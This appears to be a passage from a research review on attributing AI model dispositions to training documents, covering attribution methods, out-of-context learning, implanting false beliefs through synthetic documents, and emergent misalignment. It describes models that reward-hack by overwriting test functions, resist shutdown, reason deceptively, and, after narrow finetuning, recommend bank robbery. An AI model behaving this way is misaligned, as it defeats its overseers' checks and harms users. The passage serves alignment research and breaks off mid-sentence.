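Facts should be easier than dispositions to trace to training documents. Anyone can check whether a passage says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so researchers know roughly which passages a good attribution method should find. They have no such check for whether a passage teaches warmth or acceptance of shutdown. If attribution struggles even with capitals and birthplaces, its results for dispositions will need considerable support from other evidence.

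### Passages that state a fact and passages that strengthen it

Chang and colleagues turned 5,415 facts into sentences for their 8-billion-parameter model to complete, such as one missing the country where Carleton College is located. They searched all of the model's training text for passages that led to each answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a long-established keyword search formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain, gives rare words more weight, and uses no information about the model.

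Keyword search (BM25) was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. It placed at least one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, was 0.687 for BM25 and 0.338 for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model. One extra training step on one of them raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, against 0.83% for a passage from BM25. In the separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, against 0.52% for the sentences labelled as stating the fact.

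Part of this result follows from how Chang and colleagues measured it. A single small training step changes the answer's probability by roughly the dot product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes, so the test favours TrackStar. For facts that appear in more than 10,000 passages, TrackStar also found fewer passages stating the fact than it did for less common facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these common facts early, so their gradients had shrunk by the end of training.

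The rest of the explanation is probably that the model often guesses. In 62% of cases, TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, which may make the model more likely to produce that name. For the sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a professor in California also called Alemayehu. It does not mention Shumye's death, but it could strengthen an association between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics, which was the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

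The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, but it remained at 8 billion parameters. It may therefore be smaller in current models than in this one.

### What happens when the sentences are gone

The retraining experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues is a stricter test. They used two corpora, one with 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text and the other with 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each tested fact had at least ten sentences in the corpus naming both its subject and its answer. To get credit for a fact, the model had to rank the right answer above all other candidates in three different wordings. The filter deleted the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. It also deleted those that named only one of them, unless that name was very common.

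Accuracy on Wikipedia fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, about as small a drop as the 3.7 points on the first corpus. Both drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 of 3,221 facts, but a drop of 3.2 points amounts to only about 103, so it must have gained nearly 160 others. Some gains came from competing wrong answers becoming less likely. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may stop giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, which probably changed some answers by chance.

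For each of the lost facts, the researchers counted how many of a method's ten highest-ranked sentences named both the subject and the answer. With the best method, only 35% of these sentences did so on the first corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

| What the removed sentences contained | Best share of correct sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
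| Questions with words like "which", and words like "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| A fact, first corpus | 35% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| A fact, Wikipedia | 26% |

Sentences picked at random from the five million would almost never contain the right fact, so the methods find some relevant text. The comparison with grammar is also rough, because far more sentences use a common construction than state a single fact. Still, a developer who acted on these rankings would usually look at the wrong sentences.

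Most of what the methods found instead was related to the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length favours these fragments, because a single name makes up most of their text. Other sentences gave the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of another country.

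Counting all the single-name sentences as errors would be too harsh. The filter had removed some of them too, and the model may have learned the fact partly from those, but the scoring counted them as misses. The models were also small, with one training run for each setting. The low precision therefore has at least two sources, errors in the scores and a model that relies on indirect evidence, and the experiment does not measure how much each contributes.

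Keyword search lost its advantage in this test when Sindlinger and colleagues contrasted a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", with a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The search could use only the words that differed, "France" and "Germany", so any sentence about France would match. BM25, the keyword method, did much better when it received only the true statement. Researchers who compare gradients with keywords on a disposition, such as how a model responds to shutdown, should therefore run the keyword search both with and without the contrasting statement, or the gradients will look better than they are.

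### The order of the words

Gradient scores also depend on the order of information in a text. When Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about invented facts, including one about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Reworded sentences stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

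Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one passage scored 0.116 when each English sentence came before its translation. It scored 0.030 when the Mandarin came first, hardly more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers prepare the words it is about to predict. Training on a fact stated in one order would then update different parameters than training on the same fact in reverse. They warn that full training might still connect the two orders in ways that influence functions miss.

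The same problem could distort a comparison between facts and dispositions. One story might read "The port authority announced the switch-off, and Marlin wrote handover notes", and another "Marlin wrote handover notes after the port authority announced the switch-off". Both describe the same events, but attribution may give the first story more credit because its order matches that of a behaviour question, where the situation comes first and the assistant's reaction is scored. A researcher can control for this by writing every test document in both orders.

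### Documents that show how to solve a problem

Like a disposition, a procedure, such as a way of calculating the slope of a line, is something a model applies in cases it has never seen. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared the sources of facts and procedures in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered slopes for both models, two-step arithmetic for the smaller one and linear equations for the larger one.

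| Measure | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | 55% of questions | 7.4% of questions |
| Answer appears in the 500 most influential documents, larger model | 30% of questions | None |
| Average correlation of document scores between two questions, smaller model | 0.06 | 0.32 for slopes |
| Influence of each document, relative to the information in the answer | Usually higher | Usually lower |

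The most influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. For the larger model, a pest-control company's page about house flies ranked sixth for the question of what a housefly larva is called, but it was not in the top ten for any other question. By contrast, a worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was in the smaller model's top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Documents that explained or calculated a slope, in equations or code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

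Ruis and colleagues found that the sample did contain documents with intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked too low to make the top 500. They conclude that the models did not retrieve the answers to these sums but combined what they had learned from documents that work through similar problems.

Similar wording could explain why the reasoning questions share documents, so Ruis and colleagues also wrote control questions that look similar to them but need no reasoning. One control states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its document scores correlated with those of the real slope questions at only 0.05 on average. But only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear-equation questions correlated more strongly than the best match between one of these questions and a question of another kind, and the researchers attribute most of that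 overlap to superficial features. Layout seemed to matter for slopes too. Two slope questions with the same answer and nearly the same working correlated at 0.55, and the main visible difference was that one solution had fewer line breaks. Pairs with matching layouts correlated at 0.89 or higher.

Such rankings hardly carried over from one model to the other, which limits their use to developers. For questions that both models answered, the two sets of document scores had an average correlation of 0.02, even though the models had trained on the same data.

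### Concentrated influence and shared influence

This contrast suggests that a fact might depend on a few documents that each have a large influence, while a general skill might depend on many that each have a small one. If so, a researcher could use the pattern of a document's influence to help tell which of the two it taught. But influence can be "concentrated" or "diffuse" in two separate senses, and the evidence for each differs.

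Ruis and colleagues measured how unevenly influence is distributed among the documents for a single question, and found the opposite of what the signature predicts. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. They suggest this is because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also consider noise a possible cause. For the reasoning question with the most uneven distribution, the top document was unrelated to the question.

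Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was unevenly distributed. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of text sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They fitted a power law to the highest scores from their largest model, in which the share of sequences scoring above x falls as x^(−α). A smaller α means that rare, very influential sequences matter more. α was smallest for a reply in which an assistant plans to make paperclips without limit (2.1) and one in which it refuses to consent to being shut down (2.28). These two replies come closest to dispositions in the comparison, and the influence on them was the most concentrated, though no single sequence accounted for either reply.

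The other property is how far different questions rely on the same documents. This is where facts and procedures differed most, and a simple model makes the difference easier to interpret. Suppose that document z's score on question q is the sum of a part c(z), which all questions of that kind share, and an unrelated part e(z, q). If the parts vary by similar amounts for every question, the correlation between two questions is

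ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e)),

which is the shared fraction of the variation. When a researcher averages the scores over K questions, the unrelated parts partly cancel, and the shared fraction of the average rises to

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

About 90% of an average over 20 slope questions would be shared across the questions, given their correlation of 0.32, compared with 56% for the factual questions, whose correlation is 0.06. A ranking for "slopes" therefore makes sense, but a ranking for "facts" mixes many unrelated rankings.

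For dispositions, averaging over several hundred scenes keeps one scene's vocabulary from dominating, but it amplifies anything that all the scenes have in common. By the same formula, an average over 300 scenes with a correlation of only 0.05 would be 94% shared. That correlation is no higher than the one between real slope questions and questions that only looked like them. A ranking for "acceptance of shutdown" could be very stable and still mostly reflect that every scene is a conversation with an assistant.

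### Where social reasoning comes from

No comparable study has compared facts, procedures and dispositions directly, but one has included social judgement. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose pretraining data is public. They sorted web documents into 576 groups by topic and format and used TrackStar to score up to 10,000 documents from each group. They averaged the scores within each group because scores for single documents are unreliable.

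The questions came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA has questions about everyday situations, such as what a person will probably feel or do next, and ARC-Challenge has science questions that need reasoning. The other two tests, from the MMLU exam collection, covered knowledge of the social sciences and of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, resembled the two knowledge exams more than it resembled SocialIQA, the other reasoning test, which suggests that the main division was not between reasoning and knowledge. SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 groups correlated with those of the other three tests at 0.22 or less, while correlations among those three were as high as 0.86. Technical documentation had the strongest positive influence on the other three tests. Influence on SocialIQA was spread more evenly, and literature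 and writing about social life had a positive influence on that test but a negative one on the other three.

Surprisingly, the map's most influential group for SocialIQA combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average group, and a score that extreme may be partly due to the form of the texts. The map also leaves out Wikipedia, code and specialist mathematics collections, because its categories were designed for ordinary web pages. In the earlier Cohere models, Wikipedia was especially influential for facts, and code for reasoning.

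To test the map, Matlin and colleagues trained the base model to forget influential documents on a topic, then checked whether this did more harm than forgetting random documents on the same topic. It clearly did for SocialIQA. The evidence of greater harm was weak for the STEM exam, and there was no significant difference for the social science exam. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. The experiment therefore gives some causal support to the part of the map about social reasoning, but little to the rest.

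SocialIQA tests knowledge, because it measures whether a model can predict what people do. A model could score well on it and still be cold or manipulative. The result suggests that stories and personal writing contribute more than technical text to a model's knowledge of how people behave, and the same texts might also shape how the model itself behaves.

### Should dispositions look like procedures?

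A disposition affects a model's replies in many situations, so the training documents that support it should influence all of those replies. If the Marlin story teaches a model to accept shutdown, it should influence the model's replies in a scene about company email and another about a hospital's lifts, even though neither scene mentions ferries. The influential documents should rarely contain the exact reply, just as the documents that influenced the sums rarely contained the answers.

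However, shared influence would not prove that a document had taught a disposition. General knowledge, such as the expectation that AI systems accept shutdown, can show the same pattern, because a model could use it to answer many different knowledge questions. The pattern distinguishes specific lessons from general ones, but it does not show whether a general lesson is about what AI systems do or how the assistant itself acts. A disposition could also lack the pattern if the model learned how to act in offices from one set of documents and how to act in hospitals from another.

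A researcher could test these possibilities with four sets of questions:

- **Particular facts**, such as what Marlin did when it learned of the switch-off.
- **General expectations**, such as how AI systems usually react when their operators replace them.
- **Behaviour**, in varied scenes where the assistant itself faces replacement, each with two replies that differ only in whether it interferes.
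- **Controls**, in the same scenes and layouts, with two replies that differ in something trivial, such as whether the assistant sorts messages by date or by sender.

For every pair of questions, the researcher would correlate the scores of all documents. Where a question has two replies, each document's score would be the difference between its scores for the two. If the behaviour questions correlate much more strongly with one another than with the controls, they share something beyond layout. If they correlate no more strongly with one another than with the controls, either the model has no general disposition to accept shutdown or the scores are too noisy to detect one.

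The correlation between the behaviour questions and the general expectations would be the most informative. A low correlation would mean that the model's conduct and its beliefs about AI systems depend on different documents, so attribution could separate the two. If it were high, the result would fit the persona selection account, but attribution alone could not show whether the documents had taught the beliefs or the conduct. The researcher would have to retrain the model without those documents, or with their endings changed, and see whether its expectations and conduct still moved together after post-training.

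## How statements read in training turn into behaviour

If a model's expectations about AI systems and its own conduct depend on the same documents, there should be some route from reading a statement to behaving differently. Researchers study this route as out-of-context learning, in which a model acts or reasons in a new situation using information that appeared in its training but not in the prompt. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Taken out of context*. A model is trained on a document stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When the model later receives a question in English addressed to Pangolin about the weather, it replies in German, although the prompt doesn't mention German.

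Turning a statement into behaviour in this way takes three steps. The model must learn the statement, take it to apply to the speaker whose words the model is producing, and then act on it rather than only being able to report it. Berglund and colleagues explain the second step with a story from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

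Distinguishing these steps is useful because each can fail while the others succeed. They need not happen one after another inside the network.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Besides Pangolin, these included Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of the chatbots without any examples of their replies. They then tested the model with prompts that contained a chatbot's name and a question for it, using 100 questions per chatbot.

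At first this failed. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues think the difference was noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks did not help unless the training data also contained paraphrases. Real facts usually appear on the web in many wordings, so the paraphrases arguably made the test more realistic.

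A model could get this low score even after learning the descriptions. When new prompts asked what a chatbot's task was, even the smallest models eventually answered about as well as possible. Acting on the description was harder, and larger models did it better in both model families tested. Part of that improvement arose because small models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt. Together, the two tests measure the gap between knowledge and behaviour after training on the same documents.

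In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the AI assistant of a company called Latent. Some training documents said that Latent had released Pangolin and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but no document said both. The best model scored 9%. But with one particular prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which they could hardly have done without combining the two facts.

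### Descriptions against examples

In these experiments, nothing else in the training data conflicted with the descriptions. But an assistant also learns from example conversations, which may contradict them. Meinke and Evans (2023) tested such a conflict in *Tell, don't show*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on examples in which the assistant advises on broken objects, such as a chair, but refuses to advise on medical problems, such as an infected ear. The training data also included statements that the assistant does give advice about certain other body parts, which never appeared in the examples.

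Their measure compares a model trained on examples and descriptions with one trained on the examples alone:

effect = s × [log(p(advice) / p(refusal)) with descriptions − log(p(advice) / p(refusal)) without],

where s is +1 if the descriptions call for advice and −1 if they call for refusal. The average effect was 0.58, with a margin of 0.36 either way. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would turn a 1% chance of giving advice into slightly less than 2%. Meinke and Evans put the equivalent at 3%, and on either figure the examples win easily.

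The effect was nevertheless systematic. It also appeared in tasks about the weather and about teachers in different countries, and keyword matching could not explain it. Model size made surprisingly little difference, from 330 million to 175 billion parameters. If the effect were similar for shutdown, a few hundred statements that assistants accept shutdown would barely change a model whose example conversations showed the assistant resisting it.

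### What it takes to learn a statement

A model can predict a document without relying on it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with most of the names replaced by random strings. Other training examples defined these strings, such as by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

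In a second round of training, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions or answers. It later answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but held up over 20 runs, and it became noticeable in models with at least a billion parameters. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so one could not tell from the loss that the model would use one kind more than the other.

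One result does not fit this pattern, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it. When the questions asked directly whose name a string stood for, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen worked better than definitions with the reliable tag.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference for the more reliable source when they trained a model on descriptions of chatbots. Two invented news outlets contradicted each other about what each chatbot did, and further training examples agreed with one outlet more often. When that outlet was right 75% of the time, the model gave its version for 92% of new chatbots. The test covered only recall, though, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source were inconclusive. A newspaper report about Marlin may well influence a model more than a novel describing the same events, but experiments with random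 tags and invented outlets are weak evidence for that.

#### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between five unnamed places and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris. Each model was trained on about 5,000 such examples per place. When asked which city the label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out a typical food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

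In another task, the models saw only the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers used the probabilities that the models gave for each bias to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. The models' absolute answers were much less accurate, and the models did poorly when they had to work out a hidden mixture of two functions that had no name. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

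These results matter for dispositions because a model could learn an expectation such as "AI systems accept being switched off" from thousands of stories, just as it could infer the coin's bias from many flips. The expectation may never appear as a sentence in the training data, and no single story would be enough to teach it.

#### How deep an inserted belief goes

Synthetic documents give researchers more control over what a model learns. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true and had a language model turn this into documents such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the Llama model on 40,000 of these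 documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They judged the depth of a belief by three standards:

- **Generality.** The models used the claims in practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates several steps away, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The variety of the documents was an important reason for this, much as paraphrases had been for the chatbots.
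- **Robustness.** Most claims survived a warning that the model had just trained on something false, and a debate with another model that argued against them. A claim supplied only in the prompt spread just as widely but often collapsed under this pressure.
- **Internal representation.** Ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, mostly classed the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them, except for the most plausible claims about recent events.

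Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the same law as the error in a text it was asked to criticise. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates part of the earlier work on this technique, argues that models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and the gravity case supports that view. *What happens when you train models on false facts* also reports side effects. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the implanted beliefs spread to related ones, but unrelated beliefs changed too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs stayed the same, but the implanted beliefs spread less reliably.

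*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a variant that needs fewer resources, in which one model is trained to accept whatever facts appear in a special part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but pushback overturned the beliefs more easily than it did those trained in with documents. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the models with trained-in beliefs had 10,000 documents for their fact, while the variant had 200 to 500 for each fact.

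A document claiming that cakes should be baked at 450°F can change a model's behaviour, because a model that believes the claim will set the oven to that temperature. The model's values don't have to change, since anyone who believed the claim would do the same. Slocum and colleagues did not try to implant values or norms, so their experiments don't test whether documents can change behaviour that way.

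### Whose behaviour the statement describes

To isolate the middle step, an experiment has to keep the sentences the same and change the person they are about. Wu, Li and colleagues did this with material from cognitive therapy in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026). They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set came from one belief about the self, such as that the speaker is incapable, unlovable or worthy. The models then chose among replies to new situations, including ones about coping and memory that the training had not covered. They picked replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

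Such reactions show a character speaking, so they are demonstrations rather than statements about the character. But in three of the smaller models, Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam and as examples on a therapy worksheet. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 for Sam's thoughts and 11.2 for the worksheet. The order was the same in the other two models.

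Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgements about Sam slightly more than their judgements about themselves, and training on the models' own replies did the reverse. In both cases the two sets of judgements moved together, along with judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data. This counts against the amnesia story, on which a model should be able to learn a good deal about Sam without changing its view of itself. The models learned something closer to a view of people in general than to a fact about Sam.

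The second step may therefore not require the model to work out that Marlin and the assistant are the same kind of thing. A story about Marlin could affect the assistant simply because the lesson spreads to every character. Larger models may keep characters apart better. The comparison also relied on a questionnaire, although the main experiment found a change in behaviour. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

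### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic base models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set (150 million tokens) described a Claude that hacks its reward whenever it can, and the other (92 million tokens) described a Claude that follows the user's intent and never hacks its reward. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length with similar vocabulary, and neither contained a demonstration of it.

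The test tasks gave the models an incentive to cheat. In one, the models were asked to list likely political donors and told that only the number of donors and their wealth would count. The table gives results for the two most capable models, the larger of which was labelled XL.

| Measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
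| Reward hacking, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Both models behaved more like the Claude described in their training documents. Two other models were exceptions. The first set of documents failed to increase hacking in one, and the second set failed to reduce it in the other. Even the documents about an honest Claude made the XL model reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues believe this happened because some of those documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A document can therefore reduce a behaviour while making the model reason more about the subject of that behaviour.

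The models may have learned a fact about themselves and acted to match it, but the documents also made claims about the world, such as that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit and that hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. A model that already tended to pursue a high score could act on those claims without any change in how it represented Claude. Both sets of documents described Claude, so the experiment cannot show whether documents about another company's model would have had the same effect.

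#### What later training removed

Most of the effect remained after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer. The Haiku model trained on "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without documents. It was also the only model that succeeded.

Training closer to what a developer would use removed the worst of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried example conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both reduced attempts to overwrite tests to about zero and removed the extra deception, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning in one variant. Some milder effects remained. After reinforcement learning, models that had read about an honest Claude still hacked less, and several models still differed in how readily they tailored their answers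 to users' politics. Example conversations removed more of the effects than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the examples come from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning works with replies the model itself produces.

A behaviour that has disappeared may still affect what the model learns next. In a further experiment, the models first trained on helpful conversations, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. A test of their behaviour at that point would have shown almost no effect from the documents they had read earlier. The models then practised on tasks that rewarded hacking. All of them began to hack more, but those that had read about a reward-seeking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

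Berglund and colleagues had seen something similar with Pangolin. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a small reward for positive film reviews and a reward ten times larger for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model that had not been trained on descriptions of Pangolin never found the larger reward. One that had been trained on them answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. It then tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so a fact about Pangolin had become a habit that no longer depended on the description.

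### A belief that failed to guide later learning

Since documents can affect what a model learns afterwards, a developer might use them as a safeguard. Models that learn to hack rewards in reinforcement learning sometimes become harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during that training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it does not become harmful in unrelated situations.

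Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could deliver the same message in advance. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. By the usual tests, the model adopted this belief. It endorsed the belief, applied it to related tasks, defended it in debate and approved more of its own hacked solutions. They then trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until it hacked nearly every time.

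The documents gave no protection. Four runs with the documents ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, while five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts in the same setting did prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny think the documents may even have strengthened the link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining.

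A second set of documents, which said that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. The original model did not make this connection. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents gave reasons based on consequences much more often, while a model that learned to hack without them hardly changed. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that guides later learning but, at this scale, cannot override an old one. Li and colleagues' documents about cheese, which steered later training towards thrift or patriotism, also created new associations.

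The distinction is plausible, although the evidence comes from one model, one training environment and a modest amount of text compared with pretraining. The results look better when the documents and the later training agree. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that match its constitution, then on example replies and in varied reinforcement learning environments. It finds that each of the three helps reduce misalignment in situations unlike those in training.

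For Marlin, the existing association, which comes from fiction, is between AI and resistance to shutdown. A model could be trained on many stories about machines that hand over calmly, answer that AI systems behave this way, and still learn from a later episode of self-protection that it is the kind that resists. Neither a knowledge question nor a simple behaviour question would reveal this possibility before the later training.

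### Credit when two documents are needed

Attribution can also overcount when a behaviour depends on combining facts from different documents. When the prompt mentions only Latent's assistant, the model needs one document to learn that Pangolin answers in German and another to learn that Latent made Pangolin. Let a and b stand for how firmly it has learned each fact, and suppose that the change in behaviour is their product, ab. Removing either document eliminates the whole effect, so the separate losses add up to 2ab, twice the actual effect. Influence scores also double-count, because a × ∂(ab)/∂a + b × ∂(ab)/∂b is 2ab. When two articles repeat the same fact, the separate losses instead add up to less than the whole effect.

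The behaviour depends on the document about who made Pangolin, even though that document doesn't mention German. An attribution study of shutdown should likewise include training examples about what an assistant is, such as its name, its maker and the fact that it is an AI, even if none of them mentions being switched off. A reader looking through the top-ranked documents for stories like Marlin's would probably dismiss these examples as noise.

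Retraining without those identifying examples would also test the second step. The model should still be able to describe what Marlin did. If its own acceptance of shutdown fell to the level of a model never trained on the stories, the stories' effect would have depended on the model classifying its assistant as an AI system. If the acceptance remained, the behaviour would have transferred from one character to another, as it did from Sam to Jordan.

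## Traits learned from data that never mention them

The documents about Pangolin and about reward hacking described the behaviour they taught, so a reader could have guessed the result. Other experiments had results that a reader would not have guessed from the training data. Fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice led one model to recommend bank robbery, and fine-tuning on lists of numbers changed which animal another model named as its favourite. These experiments used thousands of very similar examples, which is far from ordinary pretraining, but they suggest that a developer may not be able to separate factual documents from character-forming ones by reading them.

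### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave toxic and malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a control in which the user asks for the same insecure code for an explicitly educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither this dataset nor one of secure code produced the broad effect. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, so the request must matter too. This fits persona selection, because a malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to slip a flaw into a stranger's software, but either might write flawed code for a teacher who asks for an example.

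Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and personal finance. For each, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour in every field, while training on the correct answers caused none. The model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit currency.

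Misalignment rates vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. In a later study, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on bad medical advice reached only 4.5%. The share of bad examples also matters. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took three quarters.

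The misalignment was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore remove nearly all of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the narrow habit of writing insecure code, even though the same examples taught both.

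### Personas or distance from the training data

To find what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether behaviour changed. The feature that affected behaviour most, which they call "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters in web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

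Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation similar to the later idea of persona selection. They argue that fine-tuning amplifies a bad persona from pretraining because that persona makes the training answers more probable, and the model then shows the persona's other behaviour too. Reinforcement learning that only rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, although a score carries far less information than a written reply. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the reasoning models even mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

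Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and needs no evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations:

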